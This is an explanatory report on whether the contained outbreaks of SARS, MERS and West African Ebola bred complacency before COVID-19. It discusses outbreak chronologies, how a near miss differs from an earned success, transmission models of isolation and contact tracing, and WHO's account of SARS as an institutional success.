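# Near-miss complacency after contained outbreaks of SARS, MERS and Ebola

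## What happened in these outbreaks, and what makes an outcome a near miss?

Near-miss complacency is the tendency of people and organizations to feel safer after an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. Writers on public health have applied the idea to three outbreaks: severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2003, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) from 2012, and the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. All three crossed borders and killed hundreds or thousands of people, but none became a pandemic, an epidemic that spreads through most of the world. People disagree about what governments and health agencies concluded from this, and whether that conclusion left them less ready for COVID-19.

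### The three outbreaks

SARS is a severe pneumonia caused by a coronavirus that was new to science in 2003. The first known patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, a city in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong. The World Health Organization (WHO) published a chronology, *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), while the outbreak was still under way. Chinese officials did not openly report the earliest cases, and WHO received its first official report, of 305 cases and 5 deaths, only on 11 February 2003. Ten days later, a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, already ill, and infected at least twelve other guests and visitors on the ninth floor. They and their contacts started outbreaks in hospitals in Hong Kong, Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and an emergency travel advisory on 15 March.

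With no vaccine or treatment for SARS, health workers relied on isolating patients, tracing their contacts and quarantining those contacts. Vietnam stopped local transmission by 28 April 2003. Taiwan was the last place to do so. It isolated its last patient on 15 June, and after two incubation periods without a new case, WHO announced on 5 July that every known chain of transmission had ended. Containment here means ending an outbreak by breaking every chain of transmission, as opposed to slowing its spread. The usual count, given for instance by the clinical reference BMJ Best Practice, is 8,098 probable cases and 774 deaths in 29 countries. The country figures in WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) add up to 8,096 cases, 1,706 of them in health workers, and the same number of deaths. The virus came back briefly in 2004, when a researcher in Beijing fell ill.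 UN News' *Human transmission of SARS in latest cases broken, UN health agency says* described a cluster of nine cases, with the city's National Institute of Virology as the likely source.

MERS, another coronavirus disease, was first identified in Saudi Arabia in 2012. Its natural host is the dromedary camel, in which it causes little or no illness, according to PreventionWeb's *Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS)*. People catch it from camels and sometimes pass it on, mostly in hospitals. In 2014, the worst year, Saudi Arabia recorded 662 cases and classed 370 as secondary, meaning the patient had caught the virus from another person. In 2015 a single traveller brought MERS from the Middle East to South Korea, where it spread through crowded hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. By April 2026 the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office had counted 2,637 confirmed cases and 965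 deaths in 27 countries, a death rate of more than one in three (WHO EMRO, 2026).

Health authorities have repeatedly ended MERS outbreaks, but camels still carry the virus and new human cases still appear. ECDC's *MERS-CoV worldwide overview* (2026), from the European Union's disease-control agency, puts the number of cases at its lowest level since 2014, though. The virus also still spreads in hospitals. In spring 2025, a patient in Riyadh who had had no contact with camels infected six health workers, according to ESCMID's *Saudi Arabia reports rise in MERS-CoV cases ahead of religious travel peak* (2025).

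The Ebola epidemic was far larger. Its first known patient was an 18-month-old boy in a Guinean village, in December 2013. By the time WHO declared an outbreak on 23 March 2014, there were 49 confirmed cases and 29 deaths. By July the virus had reached the capitals of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, the first time Ebola had moved from isolated rural areas into dense cities. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August. Liberia declared itself free of Ebola in May 2015, but had to do so again three times after new cases appeared, the last time in June 2016. In *2014-2016 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports 28,616 cases and 11,310 deaths in the three countries.

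This was a catastrophe for Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and a near miss only for the rest of the world. Liberia lost 8% of its doctors, nurses and midwives to the disease. An estimated 30,000 children lost their parents. Routine immunizations fell by 30% as money and staff went to the emergency, and treatment of malaria, HIV and tuberculosis also suffered. Seven other countries had 36 cases and 15 deaths, with most of the cases in Nigeria (20) and Mali (8). Four people fell ill in the United States after arriving or while working there, including two health workers in Dallas who had cared for an infected traveller. European or American officials who later described Ebola as a threat that did not materialize were right about their own countries but not about the places where the epidemic happened.

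On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, a different species from the one that struck West Africa. allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) reported that by August it was the deadliest Ebola outbreak in the country's history. By 2 December it had reached 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). West Africa's epidemic is still the largest on record, but the gap is smaller when only confirmed cases are counted. Laboratories confirmed only 15,227 of its 28,616 cases, and the rest were suspected or probable. The Congolese epidemic is still spreading, so it does not count as a contained outbreak.

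### Near misses, false alarms and earned successes

A near miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster and did not, at least partly through luck. This follows the management researchers Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), who define near misses as events with "some nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster" that by chance end otherwise. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) explain that near misses matter because managers tend to count them as successes, and so feel safer than before.

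Other fields use "near miss" more loosely. In patient safety, it means any incident that does not reach the patient, as defined in *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*. By that definition, a pharmacist who catches a wrong dose during a routine check has had a near miss, even if the check catches such errors every time. In computer security, *Close Calls in Cyberspace*, by van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, counts cases in which defenders stop a potentially successful attack just in time. Neither definition requires luck, so both include events that are evidence of good defences. A study of complacency needs to separate those events from ones in which luck prevented harm.

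A near miss can look like a false alarm or an earned success afterwards, because in all three a feared disaster did not happen. They differ in the probability of disaster if nobody had responded and the probability given the actual response. In a false alarm, the danger was not there, so the probability was close to zero even without a response. In an earned success, the probability was high without a response, but good defences reduced it to close to zero. In a near miss, it remained substantial despite the response, so the same officials with the same plans could have met disaster if some detail had gone differently. Because an outbreak happens only once, nobody can observe either probability directly, and people who agree on every fact of the chronology can still disagree about which kind of event it was.

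An outbreak is also made up of many smaller events, which can be of different kinds. SARS included events of all three kinds.

The defences worked in most of the countries that SARS reached. WHO reported that after its advisory of 15 March, every country with imported cases, apart from some Chinese provinces, either prevented further transmission or kept it very low. Hospital staff in newly affected countries said the advisory was one reason they recognized their first patients quickly. Vietnam, a poor country with an especially severe hospital outbreak, asked for help early, reported openly and finished with 63 cases and 5 deaths. This is good evidence that the success was earned, although it comes from WHO, which issued the advisory.

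Other places only narrowly contained SARS. Taiwan had only 23 probable cases in its first month. Then, in mid-April, a lapse in infection control at one hospital let the virus spread among staff and patients and from there into the community. Taiwan ended up with one of the largest outbreaks in the world. "Taiwan was unlucky," David Heymann, WHO's head of communicable diseases, said in WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003). Toronto believed it had beaten SARS and then had a second wave of cases, according to CIDRAP's *SARS in Toronto considered contained*. In Beijing, on 16 April, a WHO team estimated that the city might have as many as 200 cases when the official figure was 37. Four days later, Chinese authorities disclosed 339 previously unreported cases. WHO's experts had concluded in Guangdong that if China failed to control the disease, nobody would be able to control it globally, so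 for some weeks global control depended on a country whose true case numbers were unknown.

One episode shows how hard it can be to separate skill from luck. A Singaporean doctor who had treated SARS patients attended a medical conference in the United States, then boarded a flight home from New York. Before leaving, he had mentioned his symptoms by telephone to a colleague, who told the authorities. WHO identified his flight, and during a stopover in Frankfurt officials took him and two relatives off the plane and isolated them. There was no further spread from them in Germany. The alert system performed very well, within hours, but its response depended on that telephone call.

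The SARS outbreak was real, but its case counts included false alarms about individual patients. On 11 July 2003 the worldwide count stood at 8,427 probable cases and 813 deaths, according to CDC. The final total was lower, mostly because Taiwan discarded 325 cases after that date and ended with 346. In the United States, only 8 of the 27 probable cases had laboratory evidence of the virus. Some of the discarded Taiwanese patients may have had SARS after all, because laboratory information was missing or incomplete for 135 of them, and 101 of those 135 died.

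### Two readings of a contained outbreak

One way to read a mixed record like this is that the system worked: doctors noticed a new disease, agencies raised the alarm, hospitals isolated the sick, and the outbreak ended. It is then natural to infer that the same system will stop the next one. Two months after the end of the SARS outbreak, which killed 43 people in Canada, the Public Health Agency of Canada's *SARS Situation Update and Continuing National Surveillance* (2003) described a new disease "successfully contained in less than four months".

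The other reading is that the world narrowly escaped SARS. Roy Anderson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, made this case as early as January 2004 in *A serial killer still lurking in shadows* (Anderson, 2004). He gave full credit to isolation, contact tracing and WHO's coordination, but found it hard to avoid the conclusion that the world had been "very lucky". The virus did not spread very easily, patients showed symptoms well before they were most infectious, and the outbreak struck a region whose governments could impose severe measures efficiently. The international system was responsible for none of this, and the next virus might differ on every point. Anderson also named complacency as one of the major dangers that the effective control of SARS had created.

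The view that the system worked and the view that luck made the difference are consistent with the same facts. In its announcement of 5 July 2003, WHO praised Taiwan's quick and appropriate reaction and spoke of heroic efforts. In the same announcement, Heymann said that the last chain of transmission had ended "just in time", with health systems at every major site strained to the limits of their capacity. The two views lead to different decisions. Somebody who believes that the system worked has reason to maintain it, or to trim it if money is short, while somebody who believes that luck made the difference has reason to build more capacity than the last outbreak required.

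This report examines the claim that governments took these near misses as reassurance, and that this weakened later preparation. The journalist Ian Leslie made the case most directly in *Sars, Ebola and Mers were near misses* (2020), published a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic. He argued that Western governments had watched a series of outbreaks threaten to become pandemics and then subside, and so assumed that COVID-19 would subside too. Officials in Singapore, China and Taiwan, he argued, prepared better because they had fought SARS firsthand and knew that it had not faded away by itself. Leslie also counts the 2009 swine flu as a near miss, but it fits his argument poorly because it did become a pandemic, though a milder one than many had feared.

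Anderson warned of complacency sixteen years before COVID-19, so hindsight about the pandemic could not have shaped the warning, but a prediction of complacency is not evidence that complacency followed. Leslie made the diagnosis when the failures were already plain, and at such a moment almost any earlier outbreak looks like an ignored warning. To establish the claim, one would have to show that the institutions concerned really believed the reassuring reading and did not merely use its language in public. One would also have to show that this belief made their preparations weaker than they would otherwise have been, because budgets and plans shrink for many reasons unrelated to how people remember an outbreak.

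## Why could SARS, MERS and Ebola be contained?

Isolating patients and quarantining their contacts stopped SARS, but how well these measures work depends on the disease. Isolation starts only when somebody is recognizably ill, so it cannot prevent infections that the patient passed on earlier. People with SARS or Ebola pass on few infections, if any, before they feel ill. MERS spreads so poorly between people outside hospitals that most chains of infection end with little intervention.

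### When isolation is enough

In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (2004), Fraser, Riley and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out which diseases isolation and contact tracing can stop. Roy Anderson, who had warned of complacency that January, was a co-author. The model describes a typical patient with two curves over the time since infection, one for infectiousness and one for the probability that the patient still has no symptoms.

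The area under the infectiousness curve is the basic reproduction number (R0), the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes any measures. An outbreak can grow only if R0 is above 1. The two curves together give θ, the share of infections passed on by people who have no symptoms yet or never develop them. For example, with an R0 of 3 and a θ of one third, an average patient infects one person before falling ill and two afterwards.

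The last quantity is the efficacy of isolation (ε). An ε of 0.9 means that isolation prevents 90% of the infections that patients would otherwise cause once they have symptoms. The formula gives the same result whether health workers isolate 90% of patients completely or isolate every patient but reduce their infectiousness by 90%.

The effect of isolation then follows in two steps. Of the R0 infections that an average patient would cause, θ × R0 happen without symptoms, and isolation prevents none of them. The other (1 − θ) × R0 happen after symptoms begin, and a fraction 1 − ε of these still occur. Adding the two parts gives the reproduction number under isolation:

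R = R0 × (1 − ε + εθ)

An outbreak shrinks if R, the average number of people each patient infects, is below 1. If isolation is perfect (ε = 1), this requires θ < 1/R0, where θ is the share of infections that occur before symptoms and R0 is the value of R without control measures. Isolation alone can therefore stop an outbreak only if the average patient infects fewer than one person before symptoms appear. Better hospitals and stricter rules cannot change this limit, because these infections happen before anyone knows the patient is ill.

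Fraser and colleagues assumed the best case, in which isolation starts as soon as symptoms do. In practice, patients wait before they see a doctor, and doctors take time to recognize the disease. The model can include this delay by counting every infection before isolation as part of θ, so a slow response raises θ for any virus, just as more spread before symptoms would. In Hong Kong in 2003, SARS patients waited two days or more before going into hospital, even late in the outbreak. The wait was much longer at the start and fell after public announcements urged people to report early.

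Contact tracing can reach some of the infections that isolation misses. When someone falls ill, health workers look for the people that patient has already infected and quarantine them, ideally before they infect anyone else. Tracing can only start from a detected patient, so it works best where isolation already works well. Fraser and colleagues found that when isolation was more than 90% effective, tracing could reduce transmission up to fourfold further. It added little for diseases with a very low θ (the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms), because isolation was enough, or with a very high θ, because neither measure made much difference.

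These results come from a model that assumes everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and tracing finds every contact at once. A later model of COVID-19, described in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, included delays between symptoms and isolation and had a much stricter limit. With an R0 above 2.5, tracing and isolation succeeded when less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms. The threshold for control therefore depends heavily on how fast and thorough tracing and isolation are assumed to be. In both models, control gets harder as more transmission happens before symptoms.

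### SARS compared with influenza

Fraser and colleagues fitted a model to the Hong Kong outbreak and estimated the R0 of SARS at 2 to 4. Another group had estimated a wider range, from just over 1 to 7, based on how fast several outbreaks grew.

No one had directly measured θ, the share of infections transmitted by people without symptoms, so Fraser and colleagues estimated it from the course of the illness. Patients developed symptoms 4.25 days after infection on average, and the amount of virus in their bodies peaked 5 to 10 days after symptoms began. The researchers used the earliest peak in that range to make θ as large as the data allowed, and their estimate was still below 11%. The true figure may have been close to zero, because detailed studies of SARS clusters had found no confirmed case of infection from a person without symptoms. Doctors therefore had several days in which a patient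 was visibly ill but not yet very infectious.

A modelling study estimated that 30% to 50% of pandemic influenza transmission happens before symptoms. Influenza also spreads quickly, with an incubation period of about two days and an infectious period of three or four. Someone who starts to feel ill at work may not go home until the end of the day, which is a substantial delay for influenza. The model predicted that effective isolation of patients would be enough to control SARS without contact tracing, but that influenza would be very difficult to control even if isolation and tracing were both 90% effective.

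The influenza prediction is less certain than the SARS one, because Fraser and colleagues could say little about how contagious a new strain would be. Their upper limit for R0 was 21, from an outbreak at a boys' boarding school in 1978, and they gave no lower limit. A mild strain with an R0 of 1.8 and a θ of 0.4 would have a reproduction number of 0.83 under 90% isolation, so in theory isolation alone could stop it. But a one-day delay would take up a quarter to a third of the infectious period, and few health services could find and isolate nearly every patient within hours.

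The model also covered smallpox and HIV, which show that R0 alone can be a misleading guide to containment. Smallpox is more contagious than SARS, with an R0 of 4 to 10, but no more than 20% of its transmission happens before the rash appears. Isolation with effective contact tracing could stop it even at the top of that range. HIV has an R0 of at most about 5 in the general population, but people pass on more than 80% of infections before they have symptoms of AIDS. According to the model, finding patients with AIDS and tracing their contacts would have done little to slow the early pandemic.

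### The same calculation for SARS-CoV-2

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, was about as contagious as SARS when it first appeared. In *Early reports of epidemiological parameters of the COVID-19 pandemic*, Allen, Parry and Glass (2021) reviewed research published between January and April 2020 and found 52 studies that estimated the reproduction number, the average number of new cases from each patient. The estimates ranged from 0.3 to 14.8, but 33 of the studies put the number between 2 and 3. Anderson gave the same range for SARS in 2004.

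The large difference between COVID-19 and SARS was in θ, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without them. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* cites an early estimate by Ferretti and colleagues that between one third and one half of transmission came from people who did not yet have symptoms. This is at least three times the upper limit for SARS and close to the range for influenza. The estimate is based on only 40 pairs of patients in which it was known who infected whom, and it leaves out transmission from people who never develop symptoms.

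The timing of cases gives a rough check on this estimate. The serial interval is the time from the start of one patient's symptoms to the start of symptoms in the person they infect. If patients became infectious only after falling ill, the serial interval would have to be longer than the incubation period, because the second patient's incubation would begin only after the first patient had symptoms. In the studies that Allen and colleagues reviewed, mean incubation periods were 4 to 7 days and mean serial intervals were 4 to 8 days. Because the two are so similar, the average infection must have happened at about the time the first patient began to feel ill, and many must have happened earlier.

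Suppose two viruses both have an R0 of 3, and health workers isolate patients with 90% efficacy. For SARS, with θ at its upper limit of 0.11, the reproduction number becomes 3 × (1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.11), or about 0.60. For a virus with a θ of 0.44, inside the range for SARS-CoV-2, it becomes 3 × (1 − 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.44), or about 1.49. Starting from 100 cases of each, the fifth round of infection would produce about 8 new cases of SARS and about 730 of the other virus. Even perfect isolation would only lower the second virus's reproduction number to 1.32.

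The table gives the reproduction number for other combinations, always with an R0 of 3.

| Share of transmission without symptoms (θ) | 75% isolation | 90% isolation | Perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (upper limit for SARS) | just under 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 (low estimate for SARS-CoV-2) | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.44 | 1.74 | 1.49 | 1.32 |
| 0.50 (high estimate for SARS-CoV-2) | 1.88 | 1.65 | 1.50 |

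A SARS outbreak would still shrink if isolation failed to prevent almost a quarter of the infections it was meant to prevent. At an R0 of 4, the top of the Hong Kong range, isolation would have to be at least 84% effective. For SARS-CoV-2, even at the lowest estimate of θ, perfect isolation would only hold the number of cases steady.

Fraser and colleagues' result is about isolation and contact tracing, the two measures that the response to SARS had mainly relied on. They wrote that a disease above the line would need additional measures, such as restrictions on movement, so their result does not mean that nothing could have stopped SARS-CoV-2.

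The share of transmission that occurs without symptoms (θ) can also mislead when measured during an outbreak. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation* points out that this share rises whenever health workers get better at isolating the sick, because fewer of the remaining infections come from people with symptoms. In the SARS example, 11% of transmission is silent at first. Once isolation reaches 90% efficacy, silent transmission accounts for 0.33 of the remaining 0.60 infections per patient, or 55%. An official who saw that figure might conclude that isolation was failing when it was working very well. Judging whether isolation can control an outbreak requires θ and the reproduction number from the same moment.

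### Superspreading

R0 is an average, and few SARS patients infected close to that number of people. Most infected nobody or almost nobody, but a few, like the doctor at the Hong Kong hotel, infected a great many, which epidemiologists call superspreading. According to Anderson, a study of more than 1,000 people in Hong Kong who had been in contact with a confirmed SARS patient found very few infections.

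Researchers usually describe this unevenness with a number called the dispersion parameter, k. The smaller k is, the more transmission depends on a few people. Under the negative binomial distribution, which is the usual assumption, the probability that a patient infects nobody is (1 + R0/k)^(−k). With an R0 of 3 and a k of 0.2, chosen here to represent strong superspreading, 57% of patients infect nobody. If all patients were equally infectious and the number of people each infected varied only by chance, the figure would be 5%.

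Superspreading makes it largely a matter of chance whether a single imported case starts an outbreak, so it is hard to judge a country's defences by the outcome. With the same values, a chain of infection that starts from one traveller dies out 72% of the time even if nobody intervenes, compared with 6% if there were no superspreading. A country that imported one SARS patient in 2003 and had no further cases may have had an excellent health service or a patient who was not very infectious.

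If ten countries each imported one case and none responded, the probability that all ten chains of transmission would die out is about 4%. Nearly every country with imported cases contained them after WHO's March advisory, so luck alone is a poor explanation of the overall record, although some of those countries were probably just lucky.

A few superspreading events caused a large proportion of all SARS cases, and Fraser and colleagues noted that isolating the patients who started them early on would have had a dramatic effect on the epidemic. Nobody can reliably identify such patients in advance, but health workers could isolate everyone with symptoms before they became most infectious, and this stopped potential superspreaders too.

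### MERS and Ebola

Preventing a MERS pandemic has never required a strong response. Outside hospitals, the disease has an R0 below 1, so chains of infection that begin with a camel tend to die out on their own.

Saudi Arabia's figures for 2014 give a rough estimate of the MERS reproduction number. When every chain of transmission dies out, the reproduction number is about equal to the share of patients who caught the virus from another person. That share was 370 out of 662, or about 0.56. This figure includes hospital outbreaks, so the reproduction number in the wider community was probably lower, unless officials missed many mild secondary cases. At 0.56, one person infected by a camel leads to a little over two cases on average, counting the first.

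MERS spreads more easily in hospitals, because they bring very ill patients close to people who are already weak. One traveller started an outbreak of 186 cases in South Korea, far more than a reproduction number of 0.56 would suggest. The hospitals deserve credit for ending that outbreak with better infection control, but they were containing a virus that could spread widely only inside hospitals.

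Ebola can sustain an epidemic in the community. It spreads through close contact with a patient's body fluids, especially when relatives care for the sick or prepare the dead for burial. People with Ebola generally become infectious only when they fall ill, and their bodies remain infectious after death. Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *Ebola Virus Disease mathematical models and epidemiological parameters*, reviewed 522 papers on the disease and reported an average serial interval of 15.4 days and an average incubation period of 8.5 days. These figures fit this pattern, because they imply that the average infection happened about a week after the infecting patient's symptoms began.

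Ebola has no agreed R0. In the better-quality studies that Nash and colleagues found, estimates ran from 0.05 to 12. The extremes all came from the West African epidemic, and estimates from other outbreaks ranged from 1.1 to 7.7. How easily the disease spreads depends on burial customs, how families care for the sick and how soon help arrives, so a single value would not mean much. Estimates of k ranged from 0.02 to 2.2, and the lower ones imply very strong superspreading.

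When almost no transmission happens without symptoms, the formula for isolation reduces to R0 × (1 − ε). With an R0 of 2, isolation and safe burial have to prevent only a little more than half of all infections for the outbreak to shrink. West Africa still had more than 28,000 cases because for months health services did not reach that level, with too few beds and staff to isolate patients. In most of the studies reviewed, patients went into hospital 3 to 6 days after falling ill, and those who died did so about 9 days after falling ill, so families were often caring for them at home for a third or more of a fatal illness.

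Ebola spreads slowly, which helped responders recover from this late start. Fraser and colleagues estimate the doubling time of cases as roughly ln(2) × Tg/(R0 − 1), where Tg is the average time between one infection and the next. If R0 is 2 and the serial interval is used for Tg, Ebola cases double about every 11 days. Cases of a virus with the same R0 but a five-day serial interval, typical of early estimates for SARS-CoV-2, would double every three and a half days. In the month it might take to build a treatment centre, Ebola cases would grow about sevenfold, and cases of the faster virus almost four-hundredfold.

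Success against one Ebola species may not carry over to another. Of the 71 better-quality estimates of R0 in Nash and colleagues' review, 69 were for the Zaire species, which caused the West African epidemic, two were for the Sudan species, and none were for Bundibugyo, which is now spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Researchers tested a vaccine against the Zaire species during the West African epidemic, and health workers have since used it to vaccinate people around each new case. At the time of the review, no other species had a licensed treatment.

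### Why these successes say little about a silent respiratory virus

SARS, MERS and Ebola differ in many ways, but none of them spread easily through the air from people who felt well. All three fall in the part of Fraser and colleagues' diagram where control is easy. Ten more outbreaks of the same kind would have added very little information about whether viruses in the rest of the diagram could be contained.

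*The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* explains the difference between SARS and COVID-19 by comparing the latent period, from infection to becoming infectious, with the incubation period, from infection to symptoms. When symptoms come first, as with SARS, doctors can test and isolate patients before they infect anybody. When infectiousness comes first, as with COVID-19, some of the people spreading the virus can be found only by testing people who feel well. Most of those tests go to people who are not infected, which causes delays for everyone else.

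Such testing would have been impossible in 2003. Anderson wrote that even the most sophisticated tests detected only 60% to 70% of SARS infections in samples taken at various times after the start of fever, and were less reliable in the first few days. Antibody tests were very sensitive, but only from about 21 days after the start of illness. Health workers contained SARS without a good early test because they could rely on fever and other symptoms instead. With the same equipment, they would have missed many of the people spreading a virus with the same R0 but a θ of 0.44.

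Some early analyses of COVID-19 nevertheless assumed that the new coronavirus would behave like SARS or MERS. This was a natural starting point, since the virus is closely related to the one that causes SARS. But it meant assuming, before anyone had checked, that the new virus shared the trait that had mattered most to containment.

### How much was luck?

The model can roughly separate the effect of the virus from the effect of the response. Without a response, SARS has a reproduction number of about 3, and the epidemic grows until people change their behaviour or become immune. With a response that is 90% effective but a virus that spreads silently, the reproduction number is 1.49, so the epidemic still grows, though more slowly. Containment therefore needed both an effective response and a virus that did not spread silently.

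Fraser and colleagues also attributed the control of SARS to how effectively health services introduced simple measures, together with the virus's moderate transmissibility and its low infectiousness before symptoms. The shorter delays in Hong Kong are good evidence for the role of health services, because they show a health service reducing delays that matter in the model. There is less evidence for some other measures. Anderson admitted that "we understand very little" about how much travel advice and airport fever screening had limited the spread.

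The late peak in infectiousness also made SARS harder to control in hospitals. Patients were most infectious about a week into their illness, when many were already in hospital, and about 21% of all cases were among health workers. The risk was much higher in hospitals than in the community, which is why a short lapse at one hospital could do so much damage in Taiwan.

In July 2004, a year after the epidemic ended, Anderson, Fraser and colleagues (2004) went further in *Epidemiology, transmission dynamics and control of SARS* than Fraser's team had in April. They agreed that isolation and quarantine had been very effective, but attributed this to the virus's low transmissibility and late infectiousness. "We were lucky this time round," they concluded, and the world might not be so lucky with the next new disease. All four members of Fraser's April team also worked on the July paper, so the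 two papers are not independent. But other contributors to the same journal issue also considered it lucky that only a small proportion of patients were highly infectious, and that these patients did not become so before they felt ill. They thought the next outbreak might be quite different.

These scientists meant that the world had been lucky in which virus appeared. That differs from luck in the course of events, such as the telephone call that led officials to the Singaporean doctor on his flight home. If SARS returned, it would still have the traits that made it easier to contain, and a competent health service could expect to contain it again. Nobody could expect the same of a new virus. Whether SARS was a near miss therefore depends partly on whether the danger is SARS itself or new respiratory viruses in general. The defences had some margin against SARS, but it was one of the easier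 new respiratory viruses to contain.

Specialists described SARS as a lucky escape almost immediately, in widely read journals and in the press. The explanation for its containment also spread beyond the people who had modelled the outbreak. *Avian Influenza*, an article on the threat from bird flu, said SARS was contained quickly mainly because patients were not contagious before they had symptoms. It warned that isolation would work less well against influenza, because people with influenza are contagious before symptoms appear.

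In 2004, Fraser and colleagues also recommended that health agencies make it a priority to estimate R0 and θ early in any outbreak of a new disease, to find out whether it would be as easy to contain. Contact tracers can estimate both from the first few hundred patients because they routinely ask who infected whom and when each person fell ill.

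## How did SARS become a success story for global health institutions?

Epidemiologists attributed much of the containment of SARS to the nature of the virus, but WHO and several scholars of international politics credited institutions. They said a new system for detecting and fighting outbreaks had passed its first serious test. They had good evidence for this and usually added warnings. Their account is weakest when it is extended to other diseases.

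### WHO's account of its own response

WHO had been building this system since the 1990s. In April 2000 it launched the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which linked 112 existing networks of specialists so that WHO could check outbreak reports and send experts quickly. WHO also used a Canadian program that searched more than 950 news feeds and discussion groups for signs of disease. It picked up over 18,000 items a day, about 200 of which deserved a closer look.

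In mid-March 2003, WHO set up a network of 11 laboratories in nine countries to find the cause of SARS. The laboratories compared results every day, and on 27 March WHO announced that they had found a new coronavirus. On 2 April, WHO advised travellers to postpone all but essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and it later added Beijing, Toronto and Taipei. WHO called these the toughest travel advisories in its 55-year history.

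On 18 June, just before the hundredth day since its first alert, WHO published the strongest version of the success account. It argued that cases had fallen because of "monumental efforts" by governments and health workers, not through a "natural phenomenon", and that the achievement was more impressive because SARS was an especially difficult disease. It also said that new systems for collecting data and a new openness with the public would "hold the world in good stead" in the next new disease outbreak or influenza pandemic. A day earlier, WHO's director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, had told a conference that the world had seen SARS "stopped dead in its tracks", according to PBS NewsHour's *World Health Officials Declare SARS Contained, Lift Taiwan Travel Warning* (2003).

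WHO voiced doubts just as readily. In its June update, it warned that SARS could "thwart even the best preparedness plans" and asked for at least another year of surveillance. Brundtland was blunter on 5 July, when WHO announced that the outbreak was over. In a statement reprinted in the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *U.N. Health Agency Says SARS is Contained Worldwide* (2003), she said SARS had pushed even the most advanced health systems to the breaking point: "Those protections held, but just barely. Next time ..." She asked governments to hire more epidemiologists, improve surveillance and spend more on infection control in hospitals, whether the next outbreak was SARS or another new infection. These caveats also reached the public. UN News reported both the containment and the remaining threat in its headline, *SARS outbreaks contained worldwide but threat remains, UN health agency reports*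 (2003).

But many of the warnings were about SARS itself coming back. According to the American broadcaster KSL, Lee Jong-wook, who succeeded Brundtland that July, said WHO's working assumption was "that it will come back". The US National Intelligence Council wrote that the wave "has been overcome, but SARS has not been eradicated". A government that took these warnings seriously could prepare well for a second wave of SARS and still be unready for a virus that spread before people felt ill.

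### Fidler's "post-Westphalian" thesis

David Fidler, a professor of international law at Indiana University, gave the most ambitious account of SARS as a success. In *SARS* (2004), he called the virus "the first post-Westphalian pathogen". "Westphalian" refers to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which scholars conventionally treat as the start of an international order of sovereign states. In that order, each state controls what happens within its borders, other states do not interfere, and international rules bind only the states that have accepted them.

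International disease control had followed these principles since the nineteenth century. In 2003, the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules under which states report outbreaks, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO could use only information that governments supplied. Governments often broke even these limited rules, because reporting an outbreak could reduce trade and tourism. China did not break them by hiding SARS. Fidler's *China Confronts Public Health's 'New World Order'* (2004) reviewed the relevant treaties and customary law and found that China had no duty to report the disease.

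Fidler argued that two newer ideas were replacing this order. The first was that charities, companies, scientists and other non-state groups should help govern health alongside states. The second was that health governance should produce things every country can use, such as reliable data on outbreaks, rather than protect the trade of the great powers. Fidler's *Germs, governance, and global public health in the wake of SARS* (2004) describes how this shift put pressure on governments from two sides. WHO could learn about an outbreak from doctors, journalists and the internet, which made outbreaks harder to hide. It could also issue travel advice that damaged a country's economy, which gave governments a strong reason to control their outbreaks.

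China was Fidler's main example. It tried to suppress news of the outbreak until early February 2003, then admitted it but concealed its size, and hid patients from WHO staff visiting Beijing hospitals. On 18 April it reversed course, and it had the epidemic under control within two months. Fidler pointed out that neither WHO's constitution nor the IHR gave it authority to issue travel advisories against the wishes of its members. Canada complained, but no state openly challenged WHO's power to act, and in May 2003 the member states formally approved such actions. Fidler called the containment of SARS a "historic triumph" and one of the greatest achievements in infectious disease control since the eradication of smallpox.

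Fidler himself wrote that health systems in China and many other countries were still unprepared for a severe outbreak, and that it was unclear whether governments would keep up their commitment. Other writers doubted the thesis itself. Guilloux, in *David P. Fidler, SARS, Governance and the Globalization of Disease*, agreed that the fight against SARS was a success but objected that the alert network had been "far from seamless, instant or ubiquitous". SARS had probably circulated in southern China for months before the alarm, and China changed course partly because a retired army doctor spoke out. Guilloux also thought the United States could probably have resisted WHO if it had disagreed, and wondered whether WHO would have a free hand in later outbreaks.

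A more basic problem with Fidler's comparison of SARS with HIV is that HIV, unlike SARS, spreads mostly before people have symptoms. Even an identical response would have had very different results against the two viruses. Fidler noted that the world had last faced a new virus without a test, treatment or vaccine when HIV emerged in the early 1980s, and that this time it had defeated SARS. He looked to governance to explain the difference, but the comparison cannot show how much the new form of governance contributed.

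### "Successful containment" and "Dodging a Bullet"

Two later studies describe WHO's response to SARS as successful. Brender's chapter, *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2014), is subtitled "Analysis of a Successful Containment". The title of Michelson's *Dodging a Bullet* (2005) suggests a narrow escape, but its subtitle refers to "successful management", and he concluded that WHO's policies were "mostly on target" and had helped to prevent a catastrophe.

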